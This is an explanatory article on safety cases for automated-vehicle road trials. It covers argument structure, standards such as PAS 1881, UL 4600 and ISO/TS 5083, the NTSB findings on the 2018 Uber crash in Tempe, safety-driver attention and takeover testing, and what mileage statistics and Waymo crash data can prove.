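- **Goal 1:** The risk that a test car injures a pedestrian at the school crossing is within the trial's limit for pedestrians.
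  - *Context:* A zebra crossing on a 30 mph street with parked vans on both sides; the current software version; a safety driver at the wheel.
  - *Strategy:* Show that the car arrives slowly, that the ADS gives way, that the safety driver can stop the car if it doesn't, and that no other practicable safeguard is missing.
  - **Goal 2:** The car never exceeds 15 mph within 40 metres of the crossing.
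    - *Evidence:* Speed logs from 300 approaches to a copy of the crossing on a test track.
  - **Goal 3:** The ADS gives way to people on the crossing and people about to step onto it.
    - *Evidence:* 200 track runs with adult-sized and child-sized dummies, half of them in the dark; simulations of other approaches.
  - **Goal 4:** If the ADS fails to brake, the safety driver stops the car before it reaches the pedestrian.
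    - *Assumption:* Pedestrians come into view when the car is at least 15 metres away.
    - **Goal 4a:** The safety driver is watching the road.
      - *Evidence:* Training records, limits on shift length, footage from the driver-facing camera.
    - **Goal 4b:** Pressing the brake pedal always overrides the ADS.
      - *Evidence:* Override tests, including tests with deliberate faults in the software.
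    - **Goal 4c:** The safety driver reacts soon enough to stop within 15 metres.
      - *Evidence:* The stopping calculation; timed track tests in which the ADS fails without warning.
  - **Goal 5:** The company has adopted every other reasonably practicable safeguard.
    - *Evidence:* A record of the options it considered, including its decision to keep the cars away at the start and end of the school day.

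Writing the branch out like this makes it easier to challenge. For example, the 15-metre assumption could be wrong in September if the survey team measured the sight lines in August, when the school was closed and the vans were elsewhere. A specific reason for doubt like this is called a defeater, and the company has to answer it, in this case with a second survey in term time. Hawkins and colleagues mark such places in the diagram with a black square to show that the writer must add a further argument for trusting that element.

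Goals 2 and 3 may both depend on the car locating itself correctly, a weakness that is easy to miss because they look like separate protections. If the car places itself on the wrong street, it may fail both to slow down and to anticipate a crossing. The company should test that fault directly, because otherwise a reader will count the two goals as separate safeguards when they are not.

Meeting Goals 2 to 5 is not enough to establish Goal 1. The company also has to state how often the ADS can fail to give way, and how often the safety driver can be late, without the total exceeding the limit. The track runs can help estimate these rates, but 200 successful runs with dummies can't show that failures are rare enough.

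### Naming an owner and the events that force an update

The school crossing branch holds for one version of the software, one street layout and one group of safety drivers. The 2020 edition of PAS 1881 therefore requires the safety case to be a "live document", with version numbers and a log of every edit. It also requires a named person to make sure the trial complies with the safety case and answer questions about it. In the ten-car company, the head of safety does this.

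The owner needs a list of events that reopen the safety case, because people rarely volunteer to reopen one. For the ten cars, the list could include:

- a new software version, sensor or map
- a change to the streets, including parking and roadworks
- a change to the safety drivers' shifts, training or duties
- a collision or near miss, even if the other driver was at fault
- a measurement that contradicts an assumption
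- three months without any of these

The parking entry is the most likely to fail in practice. If the council moves a parking bay five metres closer to the crossing, the 15-metre assumption may no longer hold, but the council has no reason to tell the head of safety. Somebody has to ask the council regularly, or the safety drivers have to know to report a moved bay.

BSI requires the company to classify each change by its effect on safety and to check how the system performs before going back onto public roads. The ten-car company has a new release every month, so it will do this at least twelve times a year. GSN helps because the company can follow the diagram from the changed part to every goal that relies on it. If the company changes the pedestrian detector, it will need to review Goal 3 again, but probably not Goal 4b.

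Measurements can also reveal changes that nobody announced. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated lorry that must not drive in heavy snow. One claim is therefore that the lorry correctly identifies heavy snow, and the matching safety performance indicator is the share of snowfalls it misses. If that share exceeds its threshold, the company investigates. It may find that it set the threshold badly, or it may have to change the sensors, shrink the ODD and rewrite that part of the argument. Changing the threshold is cheaper and more comfortable, so a company that keeps doing so should have to explain why.

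For the ten cars, a good indicator would be how often a pedestrian first comes into view less than 15 metres from the car. The cars already have the cameras to measure it.

### Two published safety cases from London

The transport research company TRL published shortened safety cases for two London trials in late 2019. TRL also supplied the technical author of the first PAS 1881, so these safety cases are a fair guide to what its writers intended.

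TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) covers a trial by the British company FiveAI in modified Ford Mondeos. The route ran about seven miles between Croydon and Bromley, on ordinary urban roads with limits of up to 30 mph. TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) covers a trial of a Nissan minibus with StreetDrone's automated driving system. Its route was less than a mile long, on private roads open to the public at the Royal Arsenal in Greenwich, where the limit is 5 mph.

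Their controls differed accordingly:

| | StreetWise | Smart Mobility Living Lab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | Safety driver and test engineer | Safety driver, software engineer and steward |
| People on the street | None listed | At least one marshal |
| Named risks | Six, including passenger illness and safety driver distraction | Ten, including collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles |
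| Testing before the trial | Simulation, track tests, then road tests without passengers | Simulation and track tests, with passengers only in a second phase |

The speed limit probably did more for safety in Greenwich than the extra people. Using the same stopping formula, a safety driver can stop the vehicle in under 4 metres at 5 mph, compared with 35 metres at 30 mph. In Croydon and Bromley, the safety case depended much more on the driver, whom TRL called the "primary mitigation" for the risks of automated operation.

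Both documents leave out the risk ratings. TRL says its controls reduced every identified risk to a "tolerable level", but readers can't see how likely or severe it judged each risk to be before or after the controls. They also can't see the test results, the pass criteria or the argument connecting the two. *StreetWise* reports that extensive testing showed the car performing "in line with expectations", but doesn't state what those expectations were.

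These omissions matter most where a reader might reasonably have doubts. StreetDrone developed and tested its system on the Renault Twizy, a tiny two-seater, before moving it to the minibus. It did further analysis and track testing on the minibus, but the public can't tell how much of the argument still relied on the Twizy. The named risks also mix causes with outcomes. "Safety Driver distraction and/or fatigue" is listed with "collision with pedestrian", although one can lead to the other. The full safety cases may deal with this properly, but the short versions don't.

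PAS 1881's 2020 edition allows a high-level public summary if readers can follow the overall method, and TRL's summaries arguably meet that standard. A resident can learn from them what kind of work TRL did but can't check any of it. A company could publish its risk table without revealing much to competitors, though it might worry about how a lawyer would use the table after a crash. *StreetWise* names TRL as both the developer of the safety case and an independent safety assessor, so readers have more reason than usual to want the details.

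### What changes when the safety driver leaves

If the ten-car company removes its safety drivers, the school crossing branch loses Goal 4, and Goal 3 has to support much more of the argument. Suppose the ADS fails to give way to one pedestrian in 1,000, and the safety driver prevents 99 out of 100 of the resulting collisions. Together they hit one pedestrian in 100,000. Without the driver, the ADS would have to fail 100 times less often to match that rate. This assumes that the driver catches the ADS's worst mistakes as reliably as its others, which may not be true in the dark or in low sun.

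Safety drivers also do a lot of work that isn't driving, and it is easier to forget.

| Claim in the supervised safety case | Support that disappears | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian whom the ADS misses is still safe | The driver brakes | Much stronger evidence about the ADS, or a separate emergency braking system with its own evidence |
| The car doesn't keep driving in heavy rain | The driver notices and takes over | Evidence that the ADS recognises heavy rain and stops somewhere safe |
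| An attacker cannot keep control of the car | The driver uses the emergency override | Stronger security in the car and a tested way of making it stop |
| Somebody stops the trial after a serious incident | The crew apply the criteria for aborting | Automatic detection of collisions, with control-room staff who can ground the fleet |
| Firefighters can make the car safe | The driver helps them | Instructions, access and training that the company gives them beforehand |

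Remote assistants can fill some of these gaps, for example by talking to the police, but they can't replace the driver's braking. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that in British driverless pilots, the operator's safety case must include its plan for incidents and the information it gives to first responders.

The company may also need more than one safety case. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes a system in which the manufacturer and the operator each maintain their own. In that system, the regulator reads a summary report because the full documents may be too large to scrutinise. If two companies do this for a driverless pilot, they need to check what each assumes about the other. For example, the manufacturer might assume that the operator cleans the sensors every day, while the operator assumes that the car will report a dirty sensor.

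PAS 1881 no longer applies once the driver's seat is empty. Two other documents cover driverless operation, though neither is specifically about trials.

UL 4600 is an American standard from UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). According to ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the standard assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. It covers whatever the vehicle's safety depends on, including infrastructure and support services. It sets out topics that a safety case must address and lists prompts, but ULSE warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting every requirement may not be enough. ULSE added autonomous lorries to the standard in March 2023.

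ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, is closer to a guide for designing and testing the system. It covers the process from risk acceptance criteria through design and validation to monitoring on the road and managing changes. It applies to Level 4 systems, which need no human backup, and Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over. It also has requirements for things outside the ADS, such as the organisation of a robotaxi service and instructions for first responders. ISO had marked it for revision by December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

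*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using the two together. This makes sense for a driverless pilot, because the company can use UL 4600 to check that its argument leaves nothing out and ISO/TS 5083 to plan the work that produces the evidence. Neither will help much with the supervised trial. UL 4600 excludes driver vigilance and the driver's ability to take over, and ISO/TS 5083 does not cover safety during development activities, including validation, which is a large part of a trial's purpose.

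None of the three documents fully covers a trial in which the safety driver supervises from a control room. The current PAS 1881 applies only when someone is in the car, and UL 4600 doesn't cover human supervision. The company could go back to the 2020 edition of PAS 1881, which required a remotely monitored car to be at least as safe as one with an alert and competent driver at the wheel. It also required the company to show what would happen if the network connection failed.

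### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of safety cases say that companies decide to go ahead and then assemble documents to justify the decision. Loba and colleagues, two of whom work for vehicle companies, largely agree about current practice. In their experience, the car industry widely treats the safety argument as something to finish at the end.

A team that collects its evidence before writing its argument will tend to build the argument around what it has. If the ten-car company has thousands of miles of daytime driving and a dozen runs at night, it will probably write a long and convincing section about daytime driving. It may not notice how weak its evidence about night driving is, because nobody wrote down a claim that needed it. Loba and colleagues link this bias to serious accidents in aviation and cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed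 all 14 people on board. The review found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Their answer is to develop the argument and the vehicle together from the beginning. The company starts with a general pattern, fills in the details of its own system, removes the parts that don't apply and adds whatever is missing. In their lorry example, the pattern had claims about detecting that the lorry had left its ODD, but none about the lorry then carrying out a safe stop. They deliberately added that claim to the example, and they point out that a company that finds such a gap should correct the pattern as well.

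For the ten cars, this would mean writing "the ADS gives way at night" before anyone has tested whether it does. The goal would appear in the diagram with a diamond under it, and somebody would have to run the tests, restrict the cars to daylight, or explain why the trial should start anyway.

Loba and colleagues illustrate their method with one small example and have not yet shown that it makes a real vehicle safer. They also describe avoiding liability as a key reason for having a safety argument. That motive is realistic, but it could just as easily produce a document written to impress a court. Starting the argument early doesn't prevent bias either, because a manager who has already decided to launch can write a one-sided argument at any stage.

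Still, there is some evidence that the approach can work in a trial. One case study in the 2020 edition of PAS 1881 describes a real project with a safety driver on public roads, where the safety work led the team to change both the vehicle and the trial while there was still time. The team defined the ODD early, then changed it when they found unexpected hazards on the route and limitations in the ADS. Their analysis of the operation also produced requirements for the vehicle, such as a robust emergency cut-out switch and no equipment where it could block an airbag.

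An outsider can look for the same thing in the edit log that PAS 1881 requires. If the log shows that the company lowered the speed limit, took a street off the map or postponed the start before the launch, the argument probably influenced the decision. If the company only added evidence for claims that never changed, the critics may be right about it.

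## Checking that the safety driver can prevent a crash

The safety case for the school crossing, like those for most supervised trials, includes the claim that the safety driver will stop the car if the ADS fails to brake. A driving licence and a training record do not prove this, because the driver has to do four things in a row and can be too late if they fail at any of them.

| Step | How it can fail | Evidence the company needs |
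|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | The driver is using a phone, reading a screen or falling asleep | Random samples of footage from the driver-facing camera |
| Recognise the failure | The driver sees the pedestrian but assumes that the ADS will brake | Surprise failures on a test track, after a long stretch of faultless driving |
| Decide to take over | The driver waits to see what the ADS will do | Clear rules on when to intervene, and records of how late drivers leave it |
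| Act | The driver's foot is too far from the pedal, or the pedal doesn't override the ADS | Override tests and measured stopping distances |

### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Arizona shows what can happen when a company relies on a safety driver to prevent crashes without testing whether the driver can. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's independent accident investigator.

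At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph.

The safety driver was alone in the car and streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

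The ADS detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
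| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round; the ADS suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The ADS sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver turns the wheel |

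Each time the classification changed, the ADS discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crossing.

Uber had designed the one-second suppression to deal with false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the ADS waited before braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver at the start of this wait. After the wait, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

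Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second could not have prevented the crash. It could have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once, but Uber also limited how quickly the ADS could apply them.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also recreated the crash on a test track, where the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

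### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The stopping formula used for the school crossing also works here. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs

19.7 × 1.5 + 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 57 metres

The pedestrian was about 107 metres away when the ADS first detected her, which leaves 50 metres to spare. But the car was then coming out of a bend, where drivers mostly watch their own lane, and the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have noticed her yet. When the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision, which leaves 17 metres to spare.

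From there, a driver could have taken up to about 2.4 seconds to react and still stopped in time. One who took three seconds to realise that the car wasn't going to brake would have hit her at about 30 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. By the time the safety driver looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the pedestrian and could not have stopped in time even if the driver had braked instantly.

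### The assumptions behind Uber's decisions

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. It cited two further factors, which were the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

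Uber's decisions make sense only if its managers assumed certain things, whether or not anybody said so at the time.

| Decision | What managers had to assume | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress emergency braking for one second | The safety driver would take over in that second | Surprise failures on a track, with no alert |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | The ADS and the safety driver would do at least as well without it | The same dummy crossing the road in front of each system |
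| Test on city streets with software that handled jaywalkers badly | The safety driver would deal with them | Track runs in which the ADS ignores a jaywalking dummy |
| Replace two operators with one | One person could record events and still watch the road | Footage of the same people working in pairs and alone |
| Check videos rarely | Drivers would obey the phone ban, or colleagues would report them | A random sample of footage every week |
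| Have no dedicated safety manager | The head of operations could run the testing and also judge its risks | A review by somebody with safety experience and no testing targets |

Four of these decisions relied on the same safety driver as a backup. Managers may have considered each decision reasonable because of her, but she was watching her phone and could not make up for all four.

Uber at first put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It said a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and the change allowed it to run more cars. But drivers now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and they no longer had a colleague in the car who might spot a hazard or object if they used a phone.

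Losing that colleague mattered more because Uber relied on staff to report problems. It had driver-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless somebody had reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Many more could have gone unnoticed, so Uber should have checked more widely. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had checked this driver's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

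The company also knew that people crossed the road away from crossings, because its drivers routinely encountered them. It trained new drivers with motorised dummies that imitated these pedestrians. It could have used the same dummies to test whether the ADS and a bored driver could together avoid hitting one.

There was no safety department to consider these facts together. The head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. An experienced safety manager would at least have had the job of asking what would happen if the driver looked away, though they might have accepted the same risks.

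### What Uber changed before restarting

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, after internal and external reviews. It restricted its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, the formula gives a stopping distance of 26 metres instead of 57.

It had also made these changes:

- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while the ADS was driving.
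- The ADS no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also let it apply the brakes more quickly.
- The ADS kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Each car again carried two people. The second person recorded events and also watched the road.
- A camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.
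- Drivers spent at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. The earlier limit was ten hours of driving.
- A new safety department took over driver training and operational safety. Any employee could ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern.

Uber and Volvo had considered their two braking systems incompatible, but they made them work together in only nine months. They did this by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and deciding which system's commands took priority. The NTSB's report does not show whether anyone estimated before the crash how much risk this work would remove.

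Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that Uber fixed that fault. It is weaker evidence that the software would handle a different unusual situation, because the engineers already knew what had happened in this one. The NTSB judged that the changes in driver oversight had begun to address the problems. Uber expected to take four to five years to set up a full safety management system.

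### Why drivers miss failures

The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of **automation complacency**, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. People detect failures less reliably when they are rare, so a better ADS can make the safety driver less useful.

In principle, improving the ADS could make a trial more dangerous. In the earlier example, the ADS and the safety driver together hit one pedestrian in 100,000. Suppose the company halves the ADS's failure rate, but the driver relaxes and misses three failures in 100 instead of one. Together they would then hit about one pedestrian in 67,000.

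A driver who stays off the phone and watches the road may still fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then a vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that they had to avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limitations also failed to prevent this.

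These drivers looked but did not realize in time that they needed to act. A driver-facing camera would have recorded them as attentive. Trained safety drivers might do better because they know they are supervising an experimental system. But a company that assumes a failure rate of 1% rather than 28% needs its own tests to justify the difference.

Two simulator studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in cities and with modern monitoring. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people supervise an automated car on five 25-minute urban drives over about one to two weeks. The car warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any 30. The researchers still saw responses they considered alarming when the automation failed without warning. The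 participants were playing commuters on their way home, with a tablet for games and videos within reach, so they had less reason to concentrate than a paid safety driver.

Some of them also received warnings that the system could not handle a situation, with a prompt to take over. Nkusi and colleagues found that these experiences kept drivers watching and improved their interventions. A safety driver in an early trial gets many such reminders, but they become less frequent as the software improves.

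*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers on simulated urban roads at 30 mph, in daylight and in the dark. When driving manually, most reacted before a potential hazard became a real one. When supervising automation, they tended to react later, even though the researchers had told them the system could not detect any hazards. They also noticed hazards later in the dark, particularly pedestrians approaching from the left, the near side of the road in Britain.

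Lee and colleagues ran all their sessions during the day to keep tiredness out of the results. The ten cars' ODD includes driving at night, so a safety driver on a night shift might do worse than the drivers in the study.

### Shift limits

The Department for Transport's code suggests that companies limit drivers' hours but doesn't set a maximum for trials. Research doesn't establish a single safe maximum either. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* found signs of reduced attention after as little as five minutes. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, 43.8% of the robotaxi test operators surveyed felt bored and tired after an hour.

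Supervising also seems worse than driving for people who are already tired. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes three simulator studies with 59 people, who each completed two drives of about 48 minutes, one driving manually and the other supervising a self-driving car. The paper reports that supervising revealed sleepiness that did not show during manual driving.

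Some researchers doubt that laboratory findings about declining attention apply to real work. The psychologist Hancock argues that the artificial laboratory task causes much of the decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* treats this as a serious objection but notes that drivers also become worse at detecting critical events in realistic studies of automated driving.

The ten-car company could start with one-hour stints and use its cameras to check whether drivers look away more towards the end. Waymo has a fatigue management programme for its drivers, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). But limits on hours would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The driver had been on the road for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

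### Gaze monitoring

Under the 2023 text of the code, companies should monitor safety drivers' awareness and record distraction. Cameras can do this well, as long as the company doesn't assume that a driver who is looking at the road understands what is happening on it.

The time a driver can look away before being warned needs to match the trial. In Tempe, the driver looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for about five. A warning after five seconds would have come about when she looked up. At 15 mph, a car travels 13 metres during a two-second glance, which is almost the distance at which a child becomes visible at the school crossing.

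Gaze monitoring can do more good by catching a habit early. The Tempe driver's 26.5-second glance happened more than 20 minutes before the crash. If the car had reported it to a supervisor who could stop the trip, she would not have reached Mill Avenue a second time. The ten-car company therefore needs a rule for when to call a driver back and somebody to read these reports during the shift.

### A second operator

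The code advises companies to consider having more than one safety driver. A second person can spot a hazard, notice that the driver is drowsy and record events so that the driver doesn't have to. In the NTSB's view, Uber lost a layer of protection when it removed the second operator.

The evidence that a second operator helps is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The NTSB's argument is sensible, but it is based on one crash, and none of the experiments above compared one operator with two. A second person could also distract the driver by chatting, or each could rely on the other to watch the road. Uber's two-person crews before its 2018 crash did not provide two full-time observers, because the second person was assigned to work on a laptop.

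For the ten cars, a second operator would make most sense during the first few weeks, after major software changes, and at night. The company could then compare footage from cars with one and two operators. It should do so before cutting the second job, because the wage saving gives managers a reason to conclude that one operator is enough.

### Staged takeover tests

Only a surprise test can show whether a driver recognises a failure and acts in time. On a closed track, the company could have a safety driver supervise faultless driving for at least 30 minutes, then send a soft dummy into the road with the ADS's response disabled. It should repeat the test in the dark and include failures with no alert. Some takeover research measures how people respond when a car alerts them to take over, but a safety driver often has to act without an alert.

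The company should measure where the car stops as well as how quickly the driver first touches a control, and should fail a driver who reacts in one second but swerves into a cyclist. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that faster responses can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements.

The rules for when drivers should intervene also need testing. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the ADS had misclassified something. This kept the ADS driving for longer, which is useful for engineers, but used up time that a driver might need to brake. BSI says the current edition of PAS 1881 covers both emergency overrides and "proactive takeovers". The ten-car company could tell drivers to brake whenever they are unsure, and check on the track that they do.

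A small company can't run enough of these tests to show that its failure rate is very low. Suppose it tests its 20 safety drivers and all of them stop in time. If their true failure rate were 28%, as in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, the chance of this result would be about 0.1%, so the company can be fairly confident that its drivers are better than that. But if the rate were 5%, there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 passed. Repeating the test only partly helps, because a driver who has seen one surprise will expect another. The 99% success rate in the earlier example therefore remains an assumption.

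### Selection and training standards

PAS 1884 is a British standards body's guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials. SAE J3018, from the American engineering standards body SAE International, gives guidance on road testing, including the use of safety drivers. The NTSB describes SAE's original 2015 guidelines as covering driver training and oversight, the choice of routes and a gradual expansion of road testing. The guidelines did not set performance criteria or test procedures, so a company could follow them and still not know whether its drivers would stop in time.

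The Department for Transport's 2023 text requires safety drivers on public roads to hold a suitable licence and strongly recommends several years' driving experience. It tells companies not to use people whose driving history suggests a risk to the public. Safety drivers should know the system's limitations and practise switching between manual and automated control, and should preferably have extensive test-track experience. Companies should check their own rules against the June 2026 revision.

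These requirements are worth having, but they deal mainly with drivers' knowledge and skills. A company can select and train its drivers carefully and still fail to check what they do in the car. The Tempe driver had completed at least three weeks of training and had travelled the route 73 times with the ADS on. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

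### Supervising from the passenger seat or a control room

Some companies have moved the safety driver out of the driver's seat. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put a company employee in the front passenger seat. A person sitting there can watch the road almost as well as a driver can, but can't reach the driver's pedals and can't easily reach the steering wheel.

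A company could fit a second set of controls, as driving schools do, or a stop button. A button may not be enough in Britain, because the 2023 text of the code allows an emergency stop as the minimum only away from public roads, in vehicles limited to 15 mph. A stop button also cannot help when the safest response is to steer or keep moving, such as when a car is about to stop on a level crossing.

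Supervision from a control room changes all four steps. The supervisor sees only what the cameras show, can't feel the car start to swerve, and has to act through a network. The code requires the company to satisfy itself that remote control is as safe as having a driver inside the vehicle. In the supervision experiments described above, the driver was always behind a wheel, so the results don't show whether remote control is as safe. The company needs to repeat its takeover tests from the control room, with the network at its slowest.

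At the school crossing, a safety driver in the car has only about a metre to spare at 15 mph. A delay of 0.2 seconds between the camera and the supervisor's screen, or between the supervisor's pedal and the brakes, would use up that margin. If the supervisor also watches a second car, looking at the wrong screen for a moment would add a much longer delay.

If the connection fails, the car has no safety driver until the connection returns. The ADS has to detect the loss and bring the car to a safe stop without help, so the company also needs evidence that the ADS can do this.

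## Working out what miles, simulation and test tracks can prove

A company can use takeover tests to check whether its safety drivers can rescue a car. It also needs to know how often the ADS will need rescuing, and it has four sources of evidence for this.

| Source | What the company can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the ADS responds to thousands of variations of a hazard, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors and brakes would behave the same way |
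| Test track | How the real car responds to a staged hazard, and whether the simulator predicted it correctly | How often the hazard arises on the street |
| Supervised road miles | What unexpected situations the district contains, and how often the ADS and safety driver crash together | How often the ADS would crash alone, unless engineers simulate what the safety driver prevented |
| Driverless road miles | How often the ADS crashes with nobody to rescue it | Anything before the public is exposed to the risk |

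Companies use these sources together. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine testing specialists from nine companies in six countries. Eight described moving from software models to real hardware and whole vehicles, though not always in strict order, and sometimes going back to simulation when the software changed.

### The rule of three

If the ten cars drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the company can calculate how bad they could still be. Assume that injury crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then

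e^(−rn)

The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

r ≈ 3 / n

For 50,000 miles, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 / 50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles. That is 15 times the illustrative human rate of 4 per million. The true rate may be far lower, but three months without an injury crash can't show that it is.

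To rule out a rate above 4 per million, the ten cars would need to drive 750,000 miles without an injury crash, which would take nearly four years. If one injury crash occurred, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, so 50,000 miles would rule out only rates above about 95 per million. All these limits apply to the ADS and the safety driver working together.

The rule also applies to test runs. The safety case for the school crossing relies on 200 track runs in which the ADS gave way to a dummy. If it gave way every time, the company can rule out a failure rate above 3 / 200, or 1.5%. To show that the ADS fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and dummies that behave like the district's pedestrians.

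The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for deaths in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are at least as safe. The ten cars would need 1,375 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the 275-million-mile figure as the benchmark for its method.

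### Crash results from driverless cars

In 2016 no company was close to 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its safety data page gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag inflates | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
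| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human figures cover passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties. Waymo weights these figures toward the areas where its own cars drive most.

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Waymo had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the interval for that rate is proportionally wider, from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, but its upper end is still far below the human rate.

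The choice of human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and it raises the human rate to correct for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities and that it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the correction.

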